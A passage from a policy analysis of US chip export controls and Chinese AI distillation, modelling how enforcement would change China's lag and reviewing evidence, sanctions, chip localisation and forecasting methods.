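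Chinese developers could also learn from one another. Once one company has distilled an American model and published the weights of its own, others can distil freely from that model, as CNAS points out. American companies publish models too. A crackdown would therefore deprive Chinese developers only of the advantage that the best American model has over the best model still available to them. That advantage is small for a company in the middle of the Chinese field, because Kimi or Qwen would serve it nearly as well. But the company with China's best model has no better Chinese model to learn from, and the measured lag depends on that company's model.

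### Adding distillation to the lag formula

The formula for the lag, L = ln R / ln G, assumes that the follower has only its own compute, which is 1/R of the leader's, and that effective compute at the frontier grows G-fold a year. Distillation works like extra compute. Suppose it divides the compute the follower needs for a given model by a, so that a is 2 if distillation halves the compute needed to reach a given score. The follower's effective shortage then falls from R to R/a, and its lag becomes L = ln(R/a) / ln G.

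With R = 10, G = 12 and a = 2, the lag is 7.8 months. Without distillation, a is 1 and the lag is 11.1 months, so ending distillation adds about 3 months. The added lag is always ln a / ln G, regardless of the size of the chip shortage, because ln R − ln(R/a) = ln a. The table converts this lag into months.

| Help from distillation (a) | G = 7.5 | G = 12 | G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
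| 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 4.9 |

Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a developer several times, but less than ten times, more efficient, which supports using the lower rows. Lambert gives no number, but a reader who shares his view might choose 1.2 or 1.5. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development suggests 3 or more. At G = 12, the delays implied by these views differ by more than three months, about half the lag that analysts measure today.

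Partial enforcement has a smaller effect. If it reduced a from 2 to 1.5, the lag would grow by 1.4 months at G = 12.

The formula also gives the combined effect of a crackdown on distillation and the rule on rented chips. On ChinaTalk's estimates, losing all rented compute would raise the national ratio from 5.3 to 8.3. Ending distillation would reduce a to 1. If a is 2 today, the lag would rise from 4.7 months to 10.2, and the 10.2 figure would be the same whatever distillation contributes now. Even if both measures succeeded completely, the lag would be shorter than the 12 months at the bottom of Anthropic's optimistic scenario, unless the frontier also grew more slowly. With G at 7.5, the lag would be 12.6 months.

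Any slowdown would take time. Companies keep the answers they have already collected, so models released in the first months after a cut-off would still benefit from them. Chip controls and action against model theft also interact, because distillation saves a developer compute that it would otherwise spend on generating data.

### What evidence could fix the value of a

The measured lag is not enough to calculate a, because the formula contains only the ratio R/a. A six-month lag with G = 12 means that R/a is about 3.5. If American companies have 5 times as much compute as Chinese ones, a is 1.4, and if they have 11 times as much, it is 3.2. With the same lag, G = 50 and R = 5, a is 0.7, which would mean that distillation did harm. More likely, a also reflects every other difference in skill, data and method between the two countries.

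The direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the Chinese base model nor the data, and that a full-size run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are feasible. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and work as an agent, from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it gives no figure. It could publish how much more compute the student model needed to reach the same score without Claude's answers. That number would be an estimate of *a*, at least for one size of model.

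Comparing Chinese models' performance across skills has not settled how much stopping model theft would slow Chinese developers. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding benchmarks than on abstract puzzles. They may have learned coding from American models, but according to CNAS, the pattern fits equally well with Chinese companies concentrating on skills they can sell.

A sudden loss of access would be more informative, because analysts could compare the next releases of a company Anthropic shut out with those of rivals that kept access. Companies that rely heavily on distillation should fall behind those that do not, first in the skills they copied most. But the rule on rented chips takes full effect in February 2027 and will affect the same start-ups, so any later slowdown at Moonshot could come from either the rule or the loss of access.

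### Account bans and shared information

American companies have acted earlier and more often than the government. OpenAI and Microsoft were already banning suspected distillers in early 2025, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Anthropic uses classifiers to spot distillation, blocks the requests and can require proof of identity. It also shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full reasoning, which makes the answers less useful as training data.

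Efforts to block copying have had mixed results. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Safeguards on Fable did stop Zhipu, which had wanted to copy the model's cybersecurity skills before releasing GLM-5.3. Zhipu's staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they judged to be less well protected. Stronger safeguards at one company can therefore lead developers to copy a competitor's model instead.

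Security agencies recommend going further. Providers could give suspected distillers subtly altered answers or switch them to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A customer suspected by mistake would then pay for worse answers without knowing why.

Each provider sees only its own part of a copying campaign. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information on copying attempts since April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to CNAS, legal and privacy rules still keep the companies from exchanging live data. CNAS also points out that cloud companies such as Amazon sell access to the same models and promise not to show customers' requests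 to the developer, so Anthropic may not see distillation that runs through Amazon.

Distillers also hide among the grey market's many other customers, who include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China. These customers' payments keep the market going, and Uren therefore expects government efforts against it to have limited effect.

### The White House, Congress and sanctions

In a memo on 23 April 2026, the White House science office accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation campaigns. It promised to share information with companies, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. Uren found these steps underwhelming because the government had committed only to exploring penalties. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) interprets the memo as an attempt to keep global access to AI in line with American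 interests.

A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. Like the chip bills, it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends.

The Commerce Department could act without Congress by putting a company on the Entity List, which bars exports of American goods and technology to it without a licence. In June, Reuters reported that the department planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Uren writes that the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation in November,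 the day before the US and Chinese presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen, the department pointed to earlier statements like Bessent's.

BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu went on to release GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4, and by Anthropic's account it kept distilling. Just Security accepts that the list cannot stop companies from using rented chips or new subsidiaries. It proposes to start with the list, then bar American cloud companies from providing training compute and sanction the individuals and resellers involved. If that failed, the president would cut the listed companies off from the dollar system, as the United States does with sanctioned banks. Beijing could respond by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry cannot easily replace.

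In an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire said that the United States probably cannot stop distillation completely, but that distillation replaces only part of training. He would focus instead on denying Chinese developers American chips for the rest of training and keeping American cloud companies from hosting their models. He predicted that the government would ban Chinese models in the United States, or at least on American clouds, by the summer of 2027.

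Enforcement has so far made distillation harder without ending it. Unless Washington accepts a larger conflict with Beijing, a forecast for the end of 2027 should assume that a falls only partway. At G = 12, a drop in a from 2 to 1.5, or from 3 to 2, adds one to two months to the lag.

### Criminal cases

Prosecutors have had more success against employees who copy files. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, began copying the company's files in 2022. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Almost four years passed between the first copying and the verdict, longer than the period most forecasts of the AI competition cover. Such a conviction may deter other employees, but a rival keeps whatever it has already learned.

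Ding lived in California, had signed agreements with Google and took files that the company kept secret, whereas distillers mostly work in China and collect answers that the models' developers sell. According to Just Security, it is unsettled whether such answers can be trade secrets. It thinks the law against unauthorised access to computers may fit better, because the distillers used false credentials. But it expects the United States to have trouble enforcing any indictment of people in China, and it considers that companies that had copied American models faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences.

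### Would a broad ban harm legitimate research?

In 2025 Benjamin Jensen of CSIS recommended that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service. Read literally, such a law would reach far beyond China, because companies' terms forbid anyone to use their models' answers to build competing models. According to Lambert, American academics worried about these terms in 2022 and 2023, until it became clear that nobody was taking action against small developers. Lambert's institute itself relied heavily on synthetic data for Olmo 3. Elon Musk acknowledged under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget.

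Lambert also doubts that a ban could work. Any company that sells programmers access to its model makes some distillation possible, and a company that can't accept this can keep its best models inside its own products. He thinks limits on chip sales would do far more than a ban.

Supporters of enforcement reply that they can define adversarial distillation more narrowly. CNAS counts distillation as adversarial only if someone gains access without permission (for instance, with false credentials), does so on a large scale, and builds models for a foreign adversary or companies it controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has said that lawful distillation plays an important part in open innovation. A law along these lines would not cover university projects or small American developers.

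The narrower rule answers most of the objection about research, but it punishes a Chinese company for something that would only be a breach of contract if an American company did it. That makes the rule harder to present as a defence of property rights. Cheung cites a scholar at Xiangtan University who argues that copyright protects the wording of an answer but not the ability behind it. The scholar proposes that Beijing let Chinese developers distil foreign models for a fixed fee, even if the foreign companies object.

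Technical safeguards also hinder researchers. When companies hide a model's reasoning to prevent copying, outside scientists can no longer study that reasoning, and stricter identity checks make access harder for people in poorer countries.

### Stolen weights as a forecasting problem

The accusations of 2026 are about training on American models' answers. In the cases described above, no Chinese developer is accused of having the weights of a leading American model. American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights. Weight theft would be rarer than distillation, but it could remove most of the American lead in a day. The thief would have the whole model, including reasoning that paying customers cannot see, and could distil from it without accounts or usage limits.

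Suppose Chinese models normally trail by seven months, and thieves copy an American model that its developer finished one month ago. The lag drops to one month. If the thieves only run the model, the lag then grows by a month every month. After six months it is back at seven, and their own newest model is as good as the stolen one. Averaged over a year, the theft shortens the lag by 1.5 months.

If the chance of such a theft is 10 percent a year, the expected reduction in the lag is only about 0.15 months. But the chance of at least one theft in three years is 27 percent, and on any given day there is a nearly 2 percent chance that a theft in the previous two months has cut the lag below three months. A forecaster should therefore leave the central estimate almost unchanged but give more probability to a very short lag.

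The gain would last longer if the thieves kept training the stolen model or used it to speed up their research. *AI 2027* assumes something like this. In its scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027 and is still only two months behind in August, when an unimproved copy would be about six months old. How long a theft matters therefore depends on how much the stolen model helps its new owner build the next one, which depends on chips.

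Nobody has a reliable figure for the yearly probability of model theft. The best-known leak, of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, is a poor guide because Meta had already sent the weights to many outside researchers, and someone put them online within about a week. A thief working for a government would keep quiet, and the victim might not notice. Forecasters should therefore ask separately whether a theft will happen and whether an American company or agency will publicly confirm one by a certain date, because they can score only the second question.

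## What have the controls caused so far?

The lag formula predicts how much losing access to chips or to American models' answers should slow Chinese developers. Four years of controls provide some evidence to check these predictions, but analysts can observe only how Chinese AI developed under the controls. They have to estimate how it would have developed without them.

### The missing comparison

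The American lead began before the controls. OpenAI finished training the model behind the first ChatGPT in early 2022, months before BIS issued its first chip rule, and Baidu released its rival chatbot, Ernie Bot, only in March 2023. China would probably trail today even without the controls.

Chinese companies also have less money, so they would buy fewer chips than American companies even without the controls. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

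The lag formula can roughly separate the two causes. On the AI Futures Project's figures, fourfold lower spending and the 60 percent higher prices that the controls cause together produce a 6.4-fold shortage (4 × 1.6). With effective compute at the frontier growing 12-fold a year, that shortage amounts to a lag of 9.0 months. Because the formula is logarithmic, this lag is the sum of 6.7 months from lower spending and 2.3 months from higher prices.

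However, the controls may also explain some of the lower spending. Alibaba cannot spend money on chips that the controls bar companies from selling to it, and investors hesitate to fund a laboratory that cannot get compute. If the controls caused half of the spending gap (measured in logarithms), they would account for 5.6 of the 9 months.

Other policies changed at the same time. Washington restricted chips, chipmaking equipment and memory in overlapping steps and put individual companies on the Entity List. Beijing told its companies to avoid some of the chips that Washington still allowed. Chinese developers also made up for part of what they lost. Chan thinks they stayed close to the American frontier through some mix of more efficient models, smuggling, rented chips and distillation. A small measured lag could therefore mean that the controls did little, or that they did a lot but Chinese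 companies found costly ways around them.

### Rule changes as rough experiments

Economists often estimate a policy's effect from a natural experiment, in which a rule changes suddenly for reasons unrelated to the outcome they are studying. The chip rules are a poor natural experiment because BIS usually tightened them when Chinese companies were still getting chips. A rule also takes one or two years to affect models, and BIS often changed the rules again before then.

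Between October 2022 and October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's A800 and H800. These chips were slower than the banned A100 and H100 only at exchanging data with other chips, so the first year of controls did little to reduce the compute available for training. Any lag in the Chinese models of 2023 is therefore weak evidence that a chip shortage slows developers.

The October 2023 rule stopped those sales. If nothing had replaced the chips, the lag should have grown from about late 2024. The measurements show no clear growth, but Chinese companies had found other sources by then. Smuggled and rented chips make up just over half of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. *Whack-a-Chip* reports that Tencent also used the H20, which was still legal, for its Hunyuan-Large model. The rule changed where Chinese compute came from, but nobody knows how much larger the total would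 have been without it.

The halt in H20 sales from April to July 2025 was too short to affect training much. Mint reported that shortages mainly made it harder to run finished models, as when Moonshot's service was slow that July. About $1 billion of banned chips entered China in the same months, softening the effect. Chinese trade negotiators made access to advanced chips a priority, according to Hindustan Times' *How China Is Girding for an AI Battle With the U.S*. This suggests Beijing considered the shortage harmful, though it also wanted concessions for other reasons.

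The end of the halt would also have been a useful test, but within weeks of Washington's promise to restore sales, Chinese officials warned companies against buying the H20. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that officials had also encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's technology, and that a failed training run on Huawei chips had delayed one of the company's models. An analyst could attribute that delay to American controls or to Chinese industrial policy.

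Critics of the controls point to Zhipu, which released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, six months after the US added it to the Entity List. Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion piece, presents the model as proof that the restrictions are counterproductive and notes that it runs on only eight H20s. But the number of chips needed to run the model does not show how many Zhipu used to train it.

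The remote-access rule of November 2026 is a better experiment in one respect, because it followed a scandal involving Nvidia and the cloud company Megaspeed and its timing therefore had less to do with the progress of Chinese models. It also affects some developers much more than others, because they differ in how much computing power they rent.

The rental market reacted within days. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in Asia. The price of an hour on Nvidia's B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index cited by The Business Times. Asian data centres also began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The 7 percent fall is modest and other factors may have contributed, but these signs suggest that Chinese customers were losing access before the February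 licence deadline.

### What Chinese executives report

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts on 18 November that the new rule would probably slow development of the company's next model in the near term. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue* reports that his colleague James Mitchell expected little effect on the cloud business, which mainly runs finished models and can do so on a small number of domestic chips. This only partly matches 2025, when shortages hurt the running of models most. Tencent says its models have become much more efficient since then.

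On Alibaba's earnings call of 19 November, chief executive Eddie Wu said compute supply in China might be tightest in 2027 and 2028. He expected the rule to affect Alibaba's products and services next year. He forecast cloud revenue growth of 30 to 45 percent for the next financial year and more than 50 percent again in 2028. He also said Alibaba might lower its target of 20 gigawatts of computing capacity.

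Both executives had a reason to blame Washington, because their companies had just reported results below analysts' forecasts. But warning of slower models could also hurt them, since it can depress a company's share price and gives supporters of the controls evidence that the rule works. Lau and Wu also spoke on the record to investors, who can hold them to what they said. Their statements are therefore good evidence that the rule has some effect on training, but neither said how much compute his company would lose.

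Optimistic statements deserve more caution. Wu also said on the call that domestic computing power was "developing faster than we expected", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Alibaba was then preparing to list its chip subsidiary, T-Head, in Hong Kong, and analysts valued T-Head at between $20 billion and $62 billion, according to IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026). Investors will pay more for T-Head if they believe Chinese chips are catching up.

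Zhipu's board secretary, Xiao Lei, said on 27 November that he expected Chinese models to break through within 24 months and perhaps overtake foreign ones, according to 經濟通's *智譜(02513):中國大模型相對美國機會更多，於未來兩年突圍* (2026). The day before, Reuters had reported that Zhipu's next flagship was late.

Pessimists may also find it harder to speak publicly. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that a widely shared post by the Shanghai investor Bob Chen, "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour", was later taken down. Chen called the combination of chip limits and action against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term. In the same article, Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, saw almost no effect on companies that build applications, since few of them train their own models.

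MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint, according to Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures*. He also said that a redesign had made M4 55 times as efficient as two months earlier, so his complaint about compute made the engineering sound more impressive. 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) describes Chinese developers as short of both funding and compute. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports the controls, contradicts this by citing Chinese founders who said that the controls, not money, were the main obstacle.

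### The late flagships of November 2026

On 26 November 2026 Reuters published the most specific claims so far about delays. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, that month, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it was behind schedule. One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. That person said Zhipu had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that the new limits on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

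Moonshot's delay is only a forecast so far. A person told Reuters that the time between the company's releases could double without foreign compute, that domestic suppliers could not fill the gap, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027.

經濟通's summary of the Reuters report cites another source as saying that Moonshot was renting more compute in Europe and planned to talk to Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. The source said Moonshot had also begun distilling models from Google and Meta because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to copy.

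The evidence for all this is thin. The claim that GLM-5.5 is late comes from two anonymous people, and the explanation and the forecast for Moonshot come from one each. Neither company commented. Most later articles repeat Reuters and add little. For example, KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) took the delays from a German report that relied on Reuters and The Information, and it warned that all the claims came from insiders. It also cited The Information's report that Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive in developing Kimi K3, which is a useful addition.

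In *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, 吕 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai on 23 November that Zhipu's management expected to release GLM-5.5 in December. That fits the year-end target that Reuters described, but the article does not mention a delay.

The new rule can hardly have caused Zhipu to miss a November date, since it took effect only on 19 November and gives existing suppliers until February. Nervous suppliers may have cut off customers early, however. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model Zhipu had been building on, and a developer attempting such a jump could fall a month behind for ordinary engineering reasons.

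Moonshot's six-month release pattern is based on only two intervals, from Kimi K2 in July 2025 to K2.5 in January 2026 and then to K3 in July 2026. If K4 arrives in mid-2027, the interval will have doubled for observers who count K2.5 as a major release, but stayed at 12 months for those who count only whole-numbered versions. Moonshot also has a reason to use as much rented compute as it can before the February deadline, which could lead it to do some training earlier.

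Chan's distinction between post-training and pretraining, which he drew for VOA on 3 December, offers a way to tell the causes apart. If he is right, a crackdown on distillation should delay intermediate releases first, and the loss of rented compute should delay flagships.

Intermediate releases have continued so far. Moonshot released an upgraded Kimi in October, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), and Zhipu built GLM-5.4, released in November, on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. Zhipu had kept the same base model for GLM-5.3 and credited that model's improvement mainly to post-training, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*. The flagship, however, is late, and Reuters' source blames distillation safeguards for part of the delay.

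This does not refute Chan, since a flagship needs post-training too and Zhipu may have found good training data scarcer for a larger model. Intermediate releases may also have improved less than they would have with easier access to American answers. But analysts have no direct evidence of either. Several observations in the coming months would help:

- Zhipu is listed in Hong Kong, so its filings may mention a delay to its main product and give a reason.
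- If Moonshot released K4 by February 2027, the reported fears would look exaggerated. A mid-2027 release would fit them, but would also fit the 12 months between K2 and K3.
- Paul Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other developers, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on training systems. If the new rule causes the delays, Moonshot should fall further behind its own schedule than DeepSeek does.
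- BIS's decisions on licences will show how much foreign compute the rule removes. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies, which limits the scope for using a foreign intermediary.

### What econometric studies measure

China has released too few frontier models for a statistical study of its lag behind the US. Economists have studied the controls with larger samples, but they have measured trade, patents and share prices instead of AI models.

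In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a 2024 staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani, Han and colleagues examined American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. These companies became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not target. The researchers found no evidence that the companies formed new relationships with suppliers or buyers in the United States or friendly countries to replace the ones they ended.

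The affected suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, and their profitability and employment fell. In a later version of the study, Crosignani and colleagues concluded that controls impose significant costs on the companies that produce the protected technologies. The estimate covers US losses but not any security benefit. The fall in market value reflects the losses investors expected, which could differ from the companies' eventual losses.

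Chinese companies that lost American suppliers without being on any list have a reason to look for domestic ones, and so do companies that fear losing theirs.

Patent studies try to measure the flow of knowledge. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in fields that American restrictions cover with the change in other fields:

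effect = (restricted fields after − before) − (other fields after − before)

The study found that American companies' patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields relative to other fields. If, for example, applications fell from 100 to 70 a year in restricted fields and from 100 to 90 in others, the estimated effect would be a loss of 20 applications, because the decline in other fields suggests that 10 of the 30 would have disappeared anyway. Applications from China itself and from other countries did not decline significantly. Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, possibly because a shrinking American market gave them less reason to innovate for export.

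The method assumes that restricted and unrestricted fields would have followed the same trend without the controls, which is doubtful because Washington chose fields where China was advancing quickly. Patent filings in the United States also reflect where companies want legal protection, so a decline does not necessarily mean that Chinese engineers learned less.

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links all 6.7 million invention patents produced in China to their likely scientific sources, using language-processing software to match scientific phrases in the patents with papers from each country. Earlier attempts to trace Chinese patents to American science relied on patent families that represent only 1 percent of the patents filed at China's patent office. The trend toward self-reliance affects how much leverage Washington has, but the trend alone cannot show whether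 the controls caused it, and Chinese research was already growing rapidly before 2022.

Other events can distort the results of an event study, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) illustrates. The paper counts how often software developers copied, or "forked", projects on the code-sharing site GitHub each week around four American policy dates: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the revision of December 2024. It compares projects related to language models with other projects, using the week before each event as the baseline. But OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 revision. Either could explain a jump in interest in language models. The study also infers a user's region from the time of day,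 and China shares its time zone with Singapore, Taiwan and Malaysia.

### Do the controls help China build its own chips?

Critics of the controls argue that they will eventually backfire. Nvidia, which loses Chinese sales, is among them. Their argument has three premises:

1. Controls create captive demand, because Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers.
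2. That demand pays for localisation, the replacement of foreign chips and equipment with Chinese ones.
3. Localisation ends American leverage, because Washington can no longer slow Chinese AI by withholding chips.

FDD, like Anthropic, replies that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors part of its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. Those dates are correct, but they do not show what effect the controls had. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates that China put $150 billion of public money into the effort, which aimed for 70 percent domestic supply by the end of 2025 and reached about 30 percent. Chinese buyers had preferred better foreign products, so subsidies alone did not create enough customers.

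Chinese toolmakers have gained market share since the controls tightened, which supports the premise that the controls give them captive demand. CSIS reports that Chinese suppliers had only 10 to 15 percent of the domestic market for chipmaking equipment before the allied controls tightened. Their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, and reached 40 percent for the tools that etch wafers and deposit thin films. CSIS attributes the shift to the controls. But most of the gains were probably in equipment for older chips, and Chinese toolmakers may also have improved for other reasons. Beijing also reportedly told telecom operators to remove foreign chips by 2027.

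Market shares for AI chips have changed even more. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market before 2023, according to Chan. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease from 66% to 8%* reports a 2026 forecast by the investment firm Bernstein that is far above the 50 percent CSIS cites from the research firm TrendForce.

| Year | Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market | Estimate by |
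|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 41 percent | IDC |
| 2026 | 50 percent | TrendForce (forecast) |
| 2026 | Nearly 80 percent, with Nvidia at 8 percent | Bernstein (forecast) |
| 2028 | Nearly 90 percent | UBS (forecast) |

The domestic share of chips can rise without Chinese factories making more of them. If Chinese companies buy 90 chips from Nvidia and 10 from domestic suppliers, and a ban then removes 80 of Nvidia's, the domestic share rises from 10 to 50 percent with no change in domestic production. Production did grow, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to almost double in 2026, but the share exaggerates the growth. The shares also exclude rented chips and may leave out smuggled ones.

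Beijing is also a cause of captive demand. Chinese companies ordered the H200 in large numbers, so they would have gone back to Nvidia if Beijing had let them. FDD takes this kind of resistance from Beijing as proof that loosening the controls cannot restore dependence on American technology. Supporters of the backfire argument can answer that Beijing came to fear dependence because of the controls. Chan says that the restrictions on Huawei and ASML under the first Trump administration and the controls of 2022 and 2023 sharply accelerated China's chip programme.

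The premise that demand pays for localisation is also partly true. CSIS counts at least nine Chinese designers with more than 10,000 AI chips shipped or ordered, and T-Head has shipped 560,000. Running models on Chinese chips can also bring in money. DeepSeek's figures, as Global Times reports them, imply that one Huawei chip earns about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices, before costs. Global Times belongs to the Chinese state, which wants to promote domestic chips.

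But even with more money, China cannot quickly get the equipment and memory it lacks. Chan reports that SMIC is testing China's first immersion lithography machine, an older type of tool that would replace one of ASML's. A Shenzhen laboratory has built a prototype EUV machine, which CSIS says former ASML engineers reportedly made with parts from older machines. Commercial use is probably years away. The gap is larger still in memory, since hardly any of Huawei's 2026 output depends on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Wu expects Alibaba to expand its domestic supply substantially only after 2028.

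To end American leverage, Chinese chips would have to be good and plentiful enough to train leading models. Several developers have completed training runs on Chinese hardware. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips, and China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters, entirely on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. ByteDance pretrained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, and Alibaba is using T-Head chips for the next generation of Qwen.

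These runs are still small compared with what leading developers need. At 0.77 H100e per chip, China Telecom's cluster has the computing power of about 6,300 H100s, a twentieth of the 128,000 that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese developers need for a year of training and research. The best Chinese model at the end of November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came from Moonshot, which mostly trains on rented foreign compute. Chan told VOA that the real benchmark will be the performance of models trained entirely on domestic chips. By that measure, the US still had leverage in December 2026.

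Whether the controls backfire later depends on how much they speed up Chinese production and how long they keep out imports. As an example with invented growth rates, suppose China makes one million H100e of chips in 2026. With controls, it imports nothing and its output grows 80 percent a year. Without controls, its output grows 50 percent a year, but it also imports three million H100e a year.

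| Year | New compute with controls (million H100e) | New compute without controls (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 2028 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 2029 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 2030 | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| 2031 | 18.9 | 10.6 |

In this example the controls reduce China's new compute until 2029 and increase it from 2030. Counting all the chips added since 2027, China does not pass the total it would have had without the controls until 2031, or 2034 if the controls raise growth to 60 percent instead of 80. The 2030 output in the 80 percent case is close to Epoch AI's optimistic projection for Huawei, so that case assumes that Chinese factories largely overcome their shortages of memory and equipment. A forecaster who expects decisive advances in AI before 2030 can therefore accept every premise of the backfire argument and still support the controls, but one who expects those advances in the mid-2030s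 might not support them.

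## Can forecasting tournaments and policy games do better?

None of the main scenarios gives a probability for its outcomes, and it is still unclear after four years of controls how much of China's lag they caused. Forecasting platforms produce probabilities by asking many people the same narrow question and combining their answers into one crowd forecast, which they score after the event. In a policy game, people act as governments and companies, and the organisers study what they decide.

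### Turning a scenario into questions

Anthropic hopes that democracies will have "a commanding lead" by 2028, but that phrase is too vague to score. A question that can be resolved needs a date, a measure, a data source and a rule for ambiguous cases. For example, it could ask whether the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) will show the best Chinese model at least 12 months behind American models on 31 December 2028. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, so either answer is possible. The rule would have to specify which American model to measure the lag from, because that choice changed DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag by almost two months.

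The table gives one invented question for each of the four premises behind the case for controls.

| Premise | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| US policy changes how much compute Chinese developers have | Will an hour on Nvidia's B300 rent for less than $6.50 on 31 March 2027? |
| Less access lengthens the lag | Will the ECI put the best Chinese model at least 12 months behind on 31 December 2028? |
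| A longer lag changes outcomes | Will a US ally buy a government data centre built on Huawei's AI chips before 2029? |
| Those outcomes come before China makes enough good chips | Will a model trained only on Chinese chips lead all other Chinese models on the ECI before 2029? |

Each question covers only part of its premise. Rents could fall because companies built too many data centres, and a single Huawei contract would be weak evidence about diplomatic influence. Accurate forecasts on every question could therefore still mislead a reader about the scenario.

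### Foretell and *Future Indices*

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University launched a platform called Foretell in 2020 to connect narrow questions with broad scenarios. It adapted a proposal by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose team had won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, described three versions of 2025:

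- Tense Economic-Security Balance: US–China tensions rise, the AI industry booms, and the industry and the Pentagon are deeply divided.
- Virtually Integrated: tensions fall and the industry booms with a global remote workforce.
- Domestic & Securitized: tensions rise, the economy weakens and AI companies rely more on defence money.

They left out a world with falling tensions and a declining industry because experts thought it unlikely. Their method then had five steps:

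1. They broke each scenario into predictors, the trends that would lead to it, such as rising US–China tensions.
2. They chose metrics for each predictor. For tensions these were trade, US visas for Chinese citizens with exceptional abilities, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.
3. Foretell's forecasters, about 1,000 registered users who were mostly graduate students, received the past values and forecast future ones.
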